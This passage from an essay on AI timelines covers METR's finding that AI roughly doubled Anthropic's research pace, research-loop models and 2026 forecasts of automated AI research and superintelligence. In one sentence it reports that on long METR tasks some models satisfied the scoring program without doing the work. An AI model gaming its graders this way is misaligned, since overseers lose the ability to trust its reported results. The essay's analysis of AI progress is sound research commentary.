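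There are also reasons to trust METR. It took no payment, though Anthropic gave it free use of its models. Its staff had not expected a large acceleration, because they thought progress depended heavily on compute and would meet diminishing returns. METR had also openly criticized Anthropic before. In May, METR (2026) concluded that Anthropic's February report on the risks of its models did not adequately support its conclusion, partly because the report relied on a small and poorly designed staff survey.

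### Has Anthropic crossed its own threshold?

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, which sets out the safety measures the company will take as its models improve, includes a threshold for "dramatically accelerated progress due to AI". According to *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026), the threshold requires that overall progress is, or is about to become, twice as fast as the fastest rate Anthropic sustained before AI contributed much, and that the automation of research is a plausible cause. By that point, Anthropic plans to have made its models harder to steal and to be monitoring its own AI development more closely.

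In its August 2026 public risk report, Anthropic said AI made its research significantly faster, but not yet twice as fast. Benzinga (2026) noted that the company had become less confident in this assessment because its most concrete tests were reaching their maximum scores and could no longer measure improvement.

METR also read a private version of the report. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that Anthropic's central estimate in that version was just under two. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but said the overall figure could plausibly exceed two. METR calculated that one indicator in the private version implied an acceleration of 1.97.

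METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees with Anthropic that catastrophic risk from its July models was low. But METR considers it plausible that those models had already crossed the threshold. According to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*, METR also concluded that the public report "overall understates the level of acceleration".

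The published estimates rose over the autumn:

| Where the estimate appeared | Anthropic's speed-up |
|---|---|
| Public risk report, August | Less than 2 |
| Private risk report, August | Just under 2, possibly more |
| System card for Claude Opus 5.5, about six weeks before METR's report | At least 1.5 |
| System card for Claude Haiku 5.5 | 1.7 |
| METR's assessment, November | 1.9 (1.5 to 2.8) |

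A system card is the document in which a company describes its tests of a new model. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) explains that METR's figure is higher than the one for Haiku because METR added data from unreleased models. The last two rows therefore don't show that the speed-up grew between them.

The table also mixes two quantities. In August, Anthropic compared its research with what it would have achieved without AI, whereas AECI growth measures change from the past to the present. Suppose harder problems would have slowed progress to 0.8 times its old pace without AI, but with AI it runs at 1.6 times the old pace. AI has then doubled the pace of progress, although the historical record shows only a 1.6-fold increase. The historical figure can therefore understate AI's contribution, though it could also overstate it if hiring rose sharply.

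Shortly before METR published, Anthropic told investors in the filing for its stock market listing that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. Cotra, who works at METR but took no part in the assessment, thinks Anthropic already has. An interval from 1.5 to 2.8 can't show whether the company is above or below 2, but the difference between 1.97 and 2 has no practical importance. Readers of the public August report would have gotten too low a figure.

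Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic who leads much of its safety work, replied that many of METR's conclusions match his own. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reproduces his statement, in which he wrote that AI is speeding up research by an amount that is hard to determine. He accepted that the redactions make METR's work harder to check, but defended them, saying that the causes of the speed-up are commercially sensitive and could give others "a roadmap" for going faster. He promised that Anthropic would publish its own analysis within weeks.

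His argument has some force. If a few methods explain the speed-up, publishing them could spread it to every laboratory. But the arrangement lets the company being examined decide what outsiders may check, and the company made that decision while preparing to sell shares to the public. It's hard to say which way this would bias the result, because rapid progress attracts investors but crossing the threshold brings obligations.

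### How much research does AI do by itself?

Anthropic's staff told METR that AI speeds up research mainly by assisting people. Fully autonomous contributions are still minor, though METR saw signs that they will soon matter more. This agrees with the test by Kirgis and colleagues, in which agents did all the engineering for two research papers but made poor decisions about when to abandon an idea.

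Staff who used Anthropic's best internal model estimated that they were about 12 times as productive as they would have been without AI. A few months earlier, their estimate for Claude Mythos 5 was about half that. METR treats both estimates as very weak evidence. They come from informal workplace polls on Slack, which people answered with little effort. Individual productivity gains also don't add up to an equal gain for the company.

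Anthropic has published some more concrete measures. In Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, the company reported that its engineers each added eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in earlier years. It called this almost certainly an overstatement of the real gain in productivity, since it counts lines without regard to quality. Tom's Hardware reported two other results from the same publication, both unaudited:

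- On the hardest and vaguest coding tasks, Claude succeeded 76% of the time in May 2026, up 50 percentage points in six months.
- In a recurring test, each new model tries to make a piece of training code run faster. Claude Opus 4 made it about three times as fast in May 2025. Claude Mythos Preview made it about 52 times as fast in April 2026.

Little of this carried over to overall progress. The result on training code improved about seventeenfold in eleven months, while Anthropic's models improved perhaps twice as fast as before. The growth spurts that Cunningham and colleagues expect would look like this from inside a laboratory, with enormous gains on a few tasks that have clear scores and much smaller gains in everything that also depends on other tasks.

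The available figures for OpenAI mostly measure effort. In July, for example, it reported that AI coding's share of its research compute had risen a hundredfold. The company also says it is making strong progress towards building an AI researcher by March 2028. A post reproduced above Naam's essay quotes OpenAI's Noam Brown calling automated AI research the company's top priority, ahead of making models that sell. None of this establishes how much faster OpenAI's models are improving. A hundredfold rise in use is compatible with a large speed-up, or with a small one and steeply falling returns.

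### From a doubled pace back to the researchers

Researchers are only one input into AI progress, so AI must make them more than twice as fast to double Anthropic's pace. Cotra estimates the required speedup in three steps.

1. Capability depends on training compute and on algorithms. If only algorithms improve faster, they have to improve roughly 2 to 3 times as fast as before for the total to double.
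2. Better algorithms come from research labour and from experiments. If the two matter equally, and compute for experiments grows no faster than before, labour has to rise by the square of the speed-up in algorithms, or 4 to 9 times.
3. Faster progress uses up the easy ideas sooner. After several months at the higher pace, the gain from AI has to be larger still, perhaps around tenfold.

She means that it is as if each researcher had ten days to work for every calendar day. This is more demanding than having ten times as many staff, since ten people rarely get ten times as much done as one.

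The second step is the most sensitive. It uses the formula from the discussion of bottlenecks, with σ set to 1 and labour given a weight of one half. Labour would have to rise by a factor of only 3 to 5 if its weight were two-thirds, but by a factor of 8 to 27 if it were one-third. Cotra notes that her tenfold figure is close to the twelvefold gain that staff report. But a range this wide would also have matched many other answers, and the staff polls are weak evidence.

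Merged code offers a less subjective check. Kwa (2026), a METR researcher, considers what an eightfold increase in code implies if each line is as good and concise as before. In the simplest model, coding makes up half of a researcher's effort and keeps that share, so total output rises by a factor of √8, or about 2.8. Total output more than doubles in every model Kwa tried. Others at METR disagree with his assumptions, and the assumption about quality looks questionable because Anthropic itself thinks the line count overstates the gain.

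These calculations also bear on the fourfold gain that Anthropic's engineers reported in April. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* argued that the claim would have to mean Anthropic would be just as happy with no AI and technical staff who worked four hours for every hour that passed. The author thought this very unlikely. But on Cotra's original assumptions, doubling Anthropic's pace would take at least a fourfold gain. Anyone who accepts METR's estimate of the total, and the 80% that it attributes to AI, should therefore find the engineers' claim more credible than it seemed in the spring.

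### How a doubled pace can fall short of self-sustaining

In her third step, Cotra explains why a real speed-up can fade. Before AI helped much, staff and chips grew fast enough to offset the growing difficulty of research. To sustain a faster pace, research effort has to grow faster, and human staff can't supply that growth. AI therefore has to help more every year just to keep progress at its new speed.

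A research loop below the threshold for self-sustaining acceleration can still produce such a speed-up, because it amplifies growth in staff and chips. Once the pace has settled:

pace with AI ÷ pace without AI = 1 ÷ (1 − strength of the loop)

A loop sustains itself when its strength reaches one, so each measured pace implies how far the loop is below that threshold. The table assumes that AI caused all of the speed-up.

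| Pace relative to the past | Where the figure comes from | Strength of the loop | How many times stronger it would have to be |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.1 | METR's lowest alternative analysis | 0.09 | 11 |
| 1.4 | METR, with all developers' models | 0.29 | 3.5 |
| 1.9 | METR's main estimate | 0.47 | 2.1 |
| 2.8 | Top of the confidence interval | 0.64 | 1.6 |

If AI caused only 80% of the acceleration in the third row, the strength would be about 0.42 and the loop would have to become 2.4 times as strong. These values are close to the 0.56 that the published calibration gives with the engineers' fourfold figure. The agreement is somewhat reassuring because one estimate starts from engineers' reports and the other from benchmark scores.

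Suppose a laboratory with a loop strength of 0.5 stops adding staff and chips. Before it stopped, AI had raised the growth of its effective compute from tenfold to a hundredfold a year, with better algorithms contributing about thirtyfold. If the returns to research are 1 and researchers lose nothing by working in parallel, the next four doublings of algorithmic efficiency take about 3, 4, 6 and 8 months. Within four months, the laboratory is progressing more slowly than it did before AI helped. Nine years without new staff or chips would bring as much progress as two and a half years at the pace before AI helped.

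So a laboratory can double its pace and still depend on a growing supply of chips. A loop this weak would not be enough for New Spark, where automated research has to keep up the old pace by itself, unless TAI were already very close. It is also too weak for Dual Engine as Qureshi defines it. METR's measurements look more like scaling with a moderate research loop added, and Qureshi's tree has no separate scenario for that combination.

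The formula applies only to a pace that has settled, and Anthropic's may still be rising. A loop strong enough to sustain itself would also pass through a doubled pace as it accelerated, and for a while it would look the same as one that had settled there.

### Does Naam's sceptical case survive?

Naam published his essay on 27 September 2026, about six weeks before METR's report. He accepts that AI already helps to improve itself and expects progress to be extremely fast by the standards of nearly any other technology. But he disputes that this will soon lead to a runaway acceleration, and he sees no sign of one. He holds that benchmarks make AI look better at research than it is, that impressive numbers bring sharply diminishing returns, and that maintaining the pace takes exponentially more resources.

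METR's assessment counts most against Naam's estimate that the loop would have to be 5 to 10 times stronger to sustain itself. That estimate implies a current strength of 0.1 to 0.2, assuming he measures it in the same way. By the formula above, such a loop would multiply the pace of progress by only 1.1 to 1.25. METR's main estimate is far higher, and even 1.3, the lowest figure that METR says would not surprise it, is slightly above Naam's range. The analysis of all developers' models comes closer to his view. If AI caused 80% of the acceleration in that analysis, the loop would have to become about four times as strong to sustain itself.

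Naam did not have the strongest evidence against his view. In September, the public models were still consistent with Mythos being a single jump. He wrote that he could be wrong, that forecasters had repeatedly underestimated AI, and that the debate needed better data. METR supplied better data for one company, but Anthropic withheld so much of it that he can't rerun the calculation.

Naam's other arguments hold up better. METR's result covers well-specified tasks and is weak evidence about the open-ended research that he considers the real difficulty. Cotra also makes his point about resources, although she expects much faster progress than he does. Both think that AI has to keep getting more useful for the pace to continue. Cotra thinks it is reasonable to assume by default that it will, because better models should speed up researchers further, while Naam thinks the evidence points to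 diminishing returns. A single year of faster progress can't show which of them is right, since both expect AI to have helped during that year.

### Is the speed-up itself growing?

METR's time horizons for frontier models have doubled about every 129 days since 2023 (95% confidence interval 104 to 158), or grown about sevenfold each year, according to Metavert's *METR Benchmarking*. But in October 2026 METR had no horizons for several newer models, including Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5, or for Anthropic's unreleased models. So the public trend can't confirm or contradict the change that METR found at Anthropic.

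Long tasks have also become harder to score. On tasks that take people more than eight hours, METR's reviewers judged at least 16% of the apparent successes illegitimate, because models satisfied the scoring program without doing the work. The horizon at which models succeed 80% of the time has grown at about the same rate as the 50% horizon, so it remains shorter by about the same factor. This gap matters for automation because someone has to check all the work of a system that fails half its tasks.

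Revenue is weaker evidence of a growing speed-up than it first appears. Todd, in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, found that the combined revenue of frontier AI companies (excluding Google's Gemini) grew 3.2-fold in 2024, 4.7-fold in 2025, and at an annual rate of 8-fold in the first part of 2026. But OpenAI had been growing 3- to 4-fold a year and Anthropic about 10-fold. As the faster-growing company becomes a larger part of the total, combined growth rises even if neither company speeds up. For example, if one company starts with revenue of 10 and grows 3.5-fold a year, while another starts with 1 and grows 10-fold a year, their combined revenue grows 4.1-fold in the first year, 4.9-fold in the second and 6.4-fold in the third.

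Todd asked whether Anthropic could sustain close to tenfold growth a year once it made up most of the total. Its third-quarter growth of 47% is equivalent to a little under fivefold a year, so it seems that it could not in late 2026. Revenue also depends on prices and on how quickly customers adopt AI, so slower revenue growth would not prove that research had slowed.

Progress inside the laboratories over the next year should be more informative. In the simple model above, a loop with a strength of 0.5 brings a laboratory most of the way to its new pace within about a year. If Anthropic's models keep improving at about twice the old rate through 2027, the loop is probably below the threshold. If they improve at three or four times the old rate while chips and staff grow no faster than before, the loop is probably close to the threshold or above it. Outsiders would need Anthropic's compute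 figures to distinguish these cases from a third, in which the loop stays weak and the company buys chips faster. The third case is a serious possibility, because Anthropic's spending on compute and infrastructure more than quadrupled in the first nine months of 2026.

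## When would transformative AI arrive on each pathway?

Each pathway implies a speed of AI progress, but the arrival date also depends on how much more progress TAI requires, which nobody has measured. We can still see how much the pathway matters by running all five scenarios in Qureshi's tree twice, first assuming that TAI requires little more progress and then that it requires much more. Published forecasts are harder to compare because they assume different pathways and often give dates for different events.

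### One example through all five scenarios

The numbers in this example are only illustrative. Physical compute grows fivefold a year and algorithmic efficiency threefold, so effective compute grows fifteenfold a year. TAI arrives once effective compute has risen a millionfold in one version of the example and a trillionfold in the other.

The scenarios diverge after three years. In scenarios where scaling stalls, growth in physical compute falls to 1.5-fold a year. Efficiency growth rises from 3-fold to 81-fold a year where strong automation of research begins, so each year brings four years of progress at the old rate (3 × 3 × 3 × 3 = 81).

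| Scenario | What happens after year 3 | Yearly growth in effective compute | Years to TAI, millionfold gap | Years to TAI, trillionfold gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Straight Path | Nothing changes | 15-fold | 5.1 | 10.2 |
| Rising Tide | Scaling stalls for one year | 4.5-fold, then 15-fold | 5.5 | 10.6 |
| New Spark | Scaling stalls, automated research holds the old pace | 15-fold | 5.1 | 10.2 |
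| New Engine | Scaling stalls, strong automation begins | About 120-fold | 4.2 | 7.1 |
| Dual Engine | Scaling continues, strong automation begins | About 400-fold | 3.9 | 6.2 |
| No rescue | Scaling stalls, nothing replaces it | 4.5-fold | 6.8 | 16.0 |

In New Engine, for example, effective compute grows by a factor of about 3,400 in the first three years. The further factor of about 300 needed for a millionfold gain takes another 1.2 years.

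The pathway matters little when the gap is small. The five scenarios finish within about 19 months of one another, and even a stall with no rescue delays TAI by less than two years compared with Straight Path. Counting from the end of 2026, TAI arrives before 2035 in every row. When the gap is large, TAI arrives before 2035 only in New Engine and Dual Engine, and the stall with no rescue lasts until the end of 2042. So someone who expects a short timeline needs to believe in a strong research loop only if they think the gap is large.

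New Spark is more demanding than it looks in the table, because maintaining the old pace requires efficiency to grow tenfold a year, about twice as fast as before.

In Dual Engine, each year of delay in automating research postpones TAI by only six or seven months, because ordinary progress continues in the meantime. If two forecasters differ by two years on when AI will automate research but agree on everything else, their dates for TAI should therefore differ by only about one year.

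The example leaves out several things that matter much more for the large gap:

- **The research loop never fades.** To close the large gap, New Engine needs efficiency to rise more than fifty-million-fold after year 3, compared with about 180-fold for the small one. If automated research ran out of easy gains after a thousandfold improvement and efficiency then grew threefold a year again, New Engine would still close the small gap in 4.2 years. The large one would take 12.5 years, longer than Straight Path.
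- **Growth in compute never slows in Straight Path.** If growth in both compute and efficiency fell to 1.5-fold after year 5, the small gap would take 5.3 years and the large one 22.4.
- **Automation starts in year 3 in both versions.** By then, developers have covered 59% of the small gap, measured in powers of ten, but only 29% of the large one. If AI can automate research only when it is most of the way to TAI, strong loops would start later and save less time.
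- **A shortage of chips doesn't hold back automated researchers.** New Engine gets the same 81-fold growth in efficiency as Dual Engine, which is generous if experiments need compute.

The example also assumes that TAI arrives at a fixed amount of effective compute, although the right data or a new method might matter more.

### A year of revisions at the AI Futures Project

The *AI 2027* forecasts moved later and then earlier again within a year. Antena 3's *Sfârșitul vine mai târziu, AI-ul nu va mai distruge lumea în curând*, a Romanian report based on one in The Guardian, said that after the project released its new forecasting model at the end of 2025, it expected autonomous coding in the early 2030s and superintelligence in 2034.

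Forecasts then started to move earlier. The AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), published in April, covers the Automated Coder, an AI so useful that a leading company would rather lay off all its software engineers than stop using AI for coding. Daniel Kokotajlo, who leads the project, moved his median forecast for its arrival from late 2029 to mid-2028. His colleague Eli Lifland moved his from early 2032 to mid-2030.

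They had concluded that METR's time horizons were doubling every 4 to 4.5 months rather than every 5.5. Kokotajlo also lowered the time horizon he thought an Automated Coder would need, at an 80% success rate, from three years to one, because Claude Opus 4.6 had impressed him. If horizons keep doubling every four months, that change alone brings the date forward by about six months. So perhaps a third of his revision came from his judgement of how long a horizon is needed, rather than from the measured trend.

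*Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, August 2026) added a method that avoids this judgement by extrapolating how much AI speeds up programmers. Kokotajlo estimated that AI already made them twice as fast and that the extra speed was doubling every five months. He thought an Automated Coder would correspond to a twentyfold speed-up. On these estimates, the extra speed would grow from 1 to 19 times the programmers' unaided speed in about 21 months, which gives May 2028.

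This method is sensitive to the starting value. If AI had made programmers only 1.04 times as fast, Kokotajlo's rough lower bound, the same calculation would give spring 2030. If it had made them four times as fast, as Anthropic's engineers reported in April, the date would be autumn 2027. The lower bound comes from a METR study. METR thinks the study underestimated the speedup because people who expected AI to help were less willing to take part.

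After weighing this method together with others based on time horizons and revenue, the three forecasters gave these dates for the Automated Coder:

| Forecaster | 10% chance by | 50% chance by | 90% chance by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kokotajlo | January 2027 | November 2027 | April 2030 |
| Halstead | January 2027 | January 2029 | January 2050 |
| Lifland | June 2027 | January 2030 | October 2070 |

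They almost agree on how soon transformative AI could arrive, but their dates for a 90% chance of arrival are 40 years apart. Quoting only the medians hides most of this disagreement.

METR's finding that Anthropic's pace had about doubled then changed the view of Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) within days. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, published on 10 November, they calculated that AI alone had made Anthropic's progress 1.7 times as fast. Even the most aggressive version of their model, Kokotajlo's, had given less than a 4% chance of such a speed-up by then.

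All the forecasters now expect a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027, the point at which a company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than have the world's best human researchers without AI. They also give a 35 to 65% chance that Top-Expert-Dominating AI, which is better than top human experts at virtually all tasks, will arrive before 2028. This second milestone would almost certainly count as TAI, while a Superhuman AI Researcher might not.

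Their methods give different dates for the Superhuman AI Researcher:

| Method | Date |
|---|---|
| AI Futures Model, using only runs that match a 1.7-fold speed-up | February 2027 |
| Extrapolating AI's research judgement at the recent pace | July or September 2027 |
| Extrapolating how much each ECI point speeds up research | July or December 2027 |
| Extrapolating the share of Anthropic's research tasks that AI automates | Late 2027 |
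| Extrapolating staff reports of their own productivity | Mid-2028 |

The February date is the least convincing because it comes from a small and unusual set of runs in a model that had just failed to predict the present. Keeping the runs that happen to match doesn't correct whatever made the others wrong, and the forecasters could not reach strong conclusions about the cause. When they also required the runs to match a 1.2-fold speed-up in May, the dates moved later.

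The simpler methods don't depend on the model, but most of them leave out any further acceleration from automation, so their estimated dates could be too late. They also assume that the recent trend at Anthropic is real and will continue. All five methods rely on how Anthropic or its staff describe their own work, or on METR's reading of data that outsiders can't see.

The group's comparisons with *AI 2027* also seem to conflict, but they can all be true because they differ in scope. The February and August comparisons covered many kinds of progress, while the November one covered only how much AI speeds up research at one company. In February, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) found in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* that quantitative measures were advancing at about 65% of the scenario's pace. At that rate, the step from full coding automation to superintelligence would run from late 2027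 to mid-2029. By August they estimated 70 to 90%. In November they found AI-driven acceleration five months ahead of the scenario.

### Other forecasts from 2026

Paul Christiano, who heads the Alignment Research Center and recently joined OpenAI's board, also expects very fast progress. Speaking for himself in Patel's interview *Paul Christiano* (2026), he put the chance of superintelligence within a year at about one in three if development does not slow. That estimate is compatible with a median several years away. In lectures published as *One of AI’s most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm* (Christiano, 2026), he argued that much faster gains are likely within a year or two as AI automates AI research.

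Ajeya Cotra's most quoted statement, as reported by Mother Jones, is that some evidence "naively implies that we would reach extreme superintelligence within a year". The word "naively" marks this as a simple extrapolation, not a prediction. Such an extrapolation can be a useful warning even if the person making it expects something to slow the trend.

The podcast host Dwarkesh Patel allows more time, predicting that AI will match the best human experts in every field by 2030, according to his essay as quoted in The Long Game's *Dwarkesh Patel on the World After AI’s Next Leap*. Yet in Patel (2026), *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement*, he says he has argued for a year and a half that present models lack basic learning abilities, and that this limits their usefulness at work.

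AI companies talk mainly about automated research. In May 2026, Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark put the chance that an AI system would build its own successor with no human involvement at about 30% by 2027 and 60% by the end of 2028 (The Decoder, *Anthropic co-founder maps out how recursive AI improvement could outpace the humans...*, 2026). OpenAI has set a target of March 2028 for an automated AI researcher, but a target isn't necessarily a forecast, and companies have reasons to announce ambitious targets.

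The median forecast for full automation from Ege Erdil, a researcher at Google DeepMind, is 2040. Kokotajlo thinks it slightly more likely than not that companies will fully automate AI research in 2027. The two discussed full automation in Patel (2026), *AI researchers debate what we should do next*, and agreed on much more than Patel had expected.

Larger groups mostly give later dates. The Forecasting Research Institute surveyed a panel of experts in April and May 2026 and published the results in *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*. The survey used a demanding definition of AGI, requiring it to be better than a 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation. If AGI arrives before 2100, the median expert expects it in 2050 and the median superforecaster in 2047.

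The median expert also gave only an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree AGI exists before 2100. Combining the two answers gives roughly a 40% chance by 2050, so the experts' overall median is later than the headline date. The panel answered half a year before METR's report. The institute has since said that recent benchmark results suggest its median expert substantially underestimates progress.

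In July 2026, the community on the forecasting site Metaculus predicted that a "weakly general" AI would arrive in August 2028 and the first general AI in October 2032. The second milestone is harder partly because it requires physical tasks, such as assembling a model car.

AI Impacts ran the best-known survey of AI researchers in late 2023 and published it as *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024). The survey is now old, but it shows how much the answers depend on wording. Researchers gave a 50% chance that machines would do every *task* better and more cheaply than people by 2047. When asked about every *occupation*, they gave 2116 as the date. An occupation consists of tasks, so the two answers should be close. The 69-year gap suggests that many respondents had no settled view.

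### Why the dates differ

Sorting the forecasts by event explains part of the spread:

| Event | Who | Date or chance | Pathway assumed |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI can replace a company's programmers | Lifland and colleagues, August 2026 | Medians from November 2027 to January 2030 | Dual Engine |
| AI can replace its researchers | Lifland and colleagues, November 2026 | Likely in 2027 | Dual Engine |
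| AI can replace its researchers | OpenAI | Target of March 2028 | Automated research |
| AI builds its successor alone | Clark, May 2026 | 30% by 2027, 60% by end of 2028 | Automated research |
| AI beats top experts at virtually all tasks | Lifland and colleagues, November 2026 | 35–65% before 2028 | Dual Engine |
| AI matches top experts in every field | Patel, 2026 | By 2030 | Automated research |
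| Superintelligence | Christiano, November 2026 | About one in three within a year | Dual Engine |
| AGI, by a demanding definition | Forecasting Research Institute, 2026 | 2050 or 2047, if before 2100 | Any |
| AI passes a fixed set of tests | Metaculus, July 2026 | 2028 or 2032 | Any |
| Full automation | Erdil, November 2026 | Median of 2040 | Probably no strong research loop |
| Machines do all work better and more cheaply | AI Impacts, 2023 | 2047 or 2116 | Any |

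The pathway labels for individual forecasters are approximate because the forecasters don't use Qureshi's names. "Dual Engine" here means that chips keep arriving while AI takes over research.

The earliest dates are for events inside AI companies, and the latest are for automating work in general. A Superhuman AI Researcher could arrive in 2027 and full automation in 2040, but only if AI became excellent at AI research long before it could run a hospital or build a house, or if other fields were slow to adopt it. Malcolm Murray, an AI risk specialist quoted by Antena 3, stresses the "enormous inertia" of the real world. This inertia delays change in the economy, but not the date when a laboratory first has TAI.

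Forecasters also disagree about whether automated research would accelerate by itself. Erdil puts the chance of a software-only singularity (a large software intelligence explosion) in the next three years at 10 to 20%, while Kokotajlo puts it above 50%. Both see this as their main disagreement about dates. Their medians make them seem further apart than they are. As Patel notes, they don't regard the difference as huge, and both think either number calls for serious preparation.

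METR's report is more direct evidence about when AI research will be automated than about this disagreement. Tom Davidson writes in *Updates from METR report* (Davidson, 2026) that it made him much more confident that AI will soon automate AI research, but only moderately more confident that an intelligence explosion will follow. He looks at three steps: a more capable model does more research work, that work adds to total research effort, and the effort produces a more capable model.

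Davidson thinks the first step is much stronger than he had believed. On the second, he argues that a doubled pace rules out the view that a compute shortage would stop AI labour from helping much, but doesn't rule out a shortage that begins somewhat later, which he always found more plausible. He strengthens the third step a little, because some recent progress came from easy gains in reinforcement learning. The later version of his post makes the argument depend on taking METR's report at face value.

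His second point also assumes that the extra progress came mostly from labour. *I don't expect superintelligence in 2027* (Tadepalli, 2026) argues that Anthropic probably increased its compute for experiments faster than before. When AI makes researchers more productive, a company has good reason to give them more chips. In one model Tadepalli uses, twice the expected compute for experiments would by itself make progress 1.24 times as fast. If that happened, a doubled pace would be weaker evidence of what researchers can achieve without more chips.

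Some forecasters have both an early median and a very late 90% date because they expect compute growth to slow. In February, Lifland and Kokotajlo expected growth in both training compute and human research staff to slow. If AI doesn't take over research while both are still growing fast, each later year brings less progress. Lifland's August forecast, with a median of 2030 and a 90% date of 2070, is consistent with this.

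Some forecasts also set aside political choices. The August forecasts by Lifland and colleagues assume development as fast as is technically feasible, and their November forecasts assume no substantial deliberate slowdown. Christiano's one-in-three chance also depends on developers not slowing down. Metaculus and the Forecasting Research Institute ask when an event will actually happen, so their forecasters have to allow for pauses and new laws. Someone who thinks transformative AI has a 50% chance of arriving before 2028 if there is no slowdown, and that there is a 20% chance of a slowdown long enough to prevent that, should give an overall chance of 40%.

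The forecasts from November 2026 are also not independent. Lifland and colleagues call METR's report their biggest source, Cotra works at METR, and Patel's interview with Christiano discusses the report. If METR misread Anthropic's data, several of these forecasts would be too early for the same reason.

### The case for longer timelines

Erdil and Matthew Barnett make one of the best arguments against a timeline led by automated research in *Most AI value will come from broad automation, not from R&D* (Epoch AI, 2025). They argue that research contributes less to economic growth than people tend to assume, and that much of the growth comes from more capital and wider use of existing methods. They also think that doing all of a researcher's job takes such a wide range of abilities that an AI with those abilities could already do most other jobs, so broad automation would come before research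 was fully automated, or at about the same time.

This argument implies that even impressive AI would change the economy as it takes over one kind of work after another, and each kind may need its own data, equipment and chips. A sudden leap inside one laboratory would be unlikely.

The events of 2026 count against the order Erdil and Barnett expected. AI already seems to have made Anthropic's research much faster, while most executives elsewhere report no effect on productivity. AI research may be easier for AI to learn than most jobs. But Erdil and Barnett can reply that helping researchers is different from replacing them, and that the agents in the test by Kirgis and colleagues failed at the open-ended parts.

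The objection based on economic growth is weaker against scenarios in which research effort grows many times over. Research may have contributed modestly in the past because human research staff grew by only a few per cent a year, which is little guide to the effect of a much larger increase. The objection would still be good if physical steps such as drug trials held back the results.

Kokotajlo's main reply to Erdil is that many present limits are temporary. For example, AI systems need far more data than people to learn a skill, which makes it hard to automate jobs with few good records. Kokotajlo expects automated researchers to solve this fairly quickly, after which AI could learn flexibly from all sorts of experience. If he is right, a shortage of data about other jobs would delay broad automation by much less than Erdil's estimate of 2040 implies. But this assumes that automated researchers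 can find a way for AI to learn from little data, which no one has shown.

Tadepalli disputes this same step from automated research to general ability. He at first largely endorsed METR's findings, but points out that they concern only AI research, so someone who already expected AI to struggle in other fields has no reason to change their mind because Anthropic's research became faster. This objection seems right, and it affects the 35 to 65% forecast for AI that beats top experts more than the forecast for a Superhuman AI Researcher.

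Tadepalli also thinks reports of AI's usefulness are exaggerated. He calculates that if AI made each researcher seven times as fast, Anthropic would rather lose 98% of its researchers or 91% of its compute for experiments than give up frontier AI. He doubts its staff would agree. When OpenAI asked its researchers a similar question, the median answer was that they would give up 40% of headcount or 30% of their team's compute to keep frontier AI. Tadepalli calculates that these answers imply a speed-up of only about 1.3 times for each researcher and 1.10 to 1.12 times for overall progress.

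The OpenAI figure probably understates AI's total contribution, because the question compared frontier AI with the older GPT-5.2 rather than with no AI. Tadepalli himself expects the true effect to be somewhat higher. But asking people what they would give up seems more informative than asking how many times faster they feel.

OpenAI's results on the pace of progress also differ from Anthropic's. On a measure similar to METR's main one, OpenAI found only a small increase in how fast its models were improving, as Mother Jones reports, even though many employees used AI resources worth tens of thousands of dollars a day. The two companies may really be progressing at different rates, but if they aren't, a forecast based on Anthropic alone puts transformative AI too early.

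Google DeepMind's recovery supports the same conclusion. Tadepalli notes that its new Gemini models caught up with the public models of OpenAI and Anthropic, although many observers thought DeepMind's internal models were weaker. That would be surprising if better internal AI already determined which company leads. But it's weak evidence against fast progress in general, since every company could be speeding up at once. Tadepalli also accepts that DeepMind may still be behind on unreleased models.

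Another objection is that benchmark trends may not carry over to ordinary work. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam uses data on AI use inside OpenAI and Google and finds that AI completes much shorter tasks there than METR's trend or *AI 2027* would suggest. The length of task that AI could complete at OpenAI with an 80% success rate also grew much more slowly between June and October 2026 than in either projection. These data are better evidence about messy work than a benchmark is, but they cover only a few months, and people may have given newer models harder tasks.

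Erdil expects considerable progress well before 2040, his median date for transformative AI. By the end of 2027, he expects AI that can beat any game on the video game store Steam and control robots that fold laundry at roughly human speed. His long timeline could still be right if both happen.

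## What should governments and developers do differently on each pathway?

Two pathways can produce TAI in the same year and still call for different policies. Qureshi argues that the pathway matters as well as the date, because it influences what kind of transformative system comes first, how far AI has gone beyond that system by 2035, and what warning signs appear along the way. She describes this discussion as speculative. Most entries in the table are also inferences from how each pathway works, since nobody has yet observed one from start to finish.

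| | Compute leads (Straight Path, Rising Tide) | Automated research leads (New Spark, New Engine) | Both lead (Dual Engine) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warning | Years | Months, mostly for people inside the laboratory | Years of visible construction, then perhaps only weeks |
| Who leads | Whoever has the most chips and capital | Whoever has the best AI researchers and methods | A company with all of these, whose lead may grow |
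| Visibility from outside | High for chips and spending | Low | High for the chips, low for their use |
| What slows it | Limits on chips, power and large training runs | Limits on the use of AI in AI research | Either, though limits on chips work less well as the loop gets stronger |
| First transformative system | Broadly skilled, expensive to run | Best at AI research, uneven elsewhere | Best at AI research, with enough chips for very many copies |

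A compute-led system would get its broad skills from a very large general training run. It might cost so much to run that few customers could use it at first, which would give everyone else some time to adjust. A research-led system would be best at the work its developer needed most. It might seem unimpressive to a doctor or a lawyer, so outsiders could easily underestimate it.

The pathway also affects how long the first transformative system remains the best one. In the earlier example with a small gap, TAI arrives around the end of 2031 in Straight Path and around the end of 2030 in Dual Engine. After that, effective compute in Straight Path grows another 40,000-fold by the end of 2035, which is about four more years of ordinary progress. In Dual Engine, it would grow more than ten-trillionfold by the same date if physical limits allowed it. A government on the Dual Engine pathway might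 therefore face superintelligence before it finished writing its rules for TAI.

### Rules about chips suit a compute-led pathway

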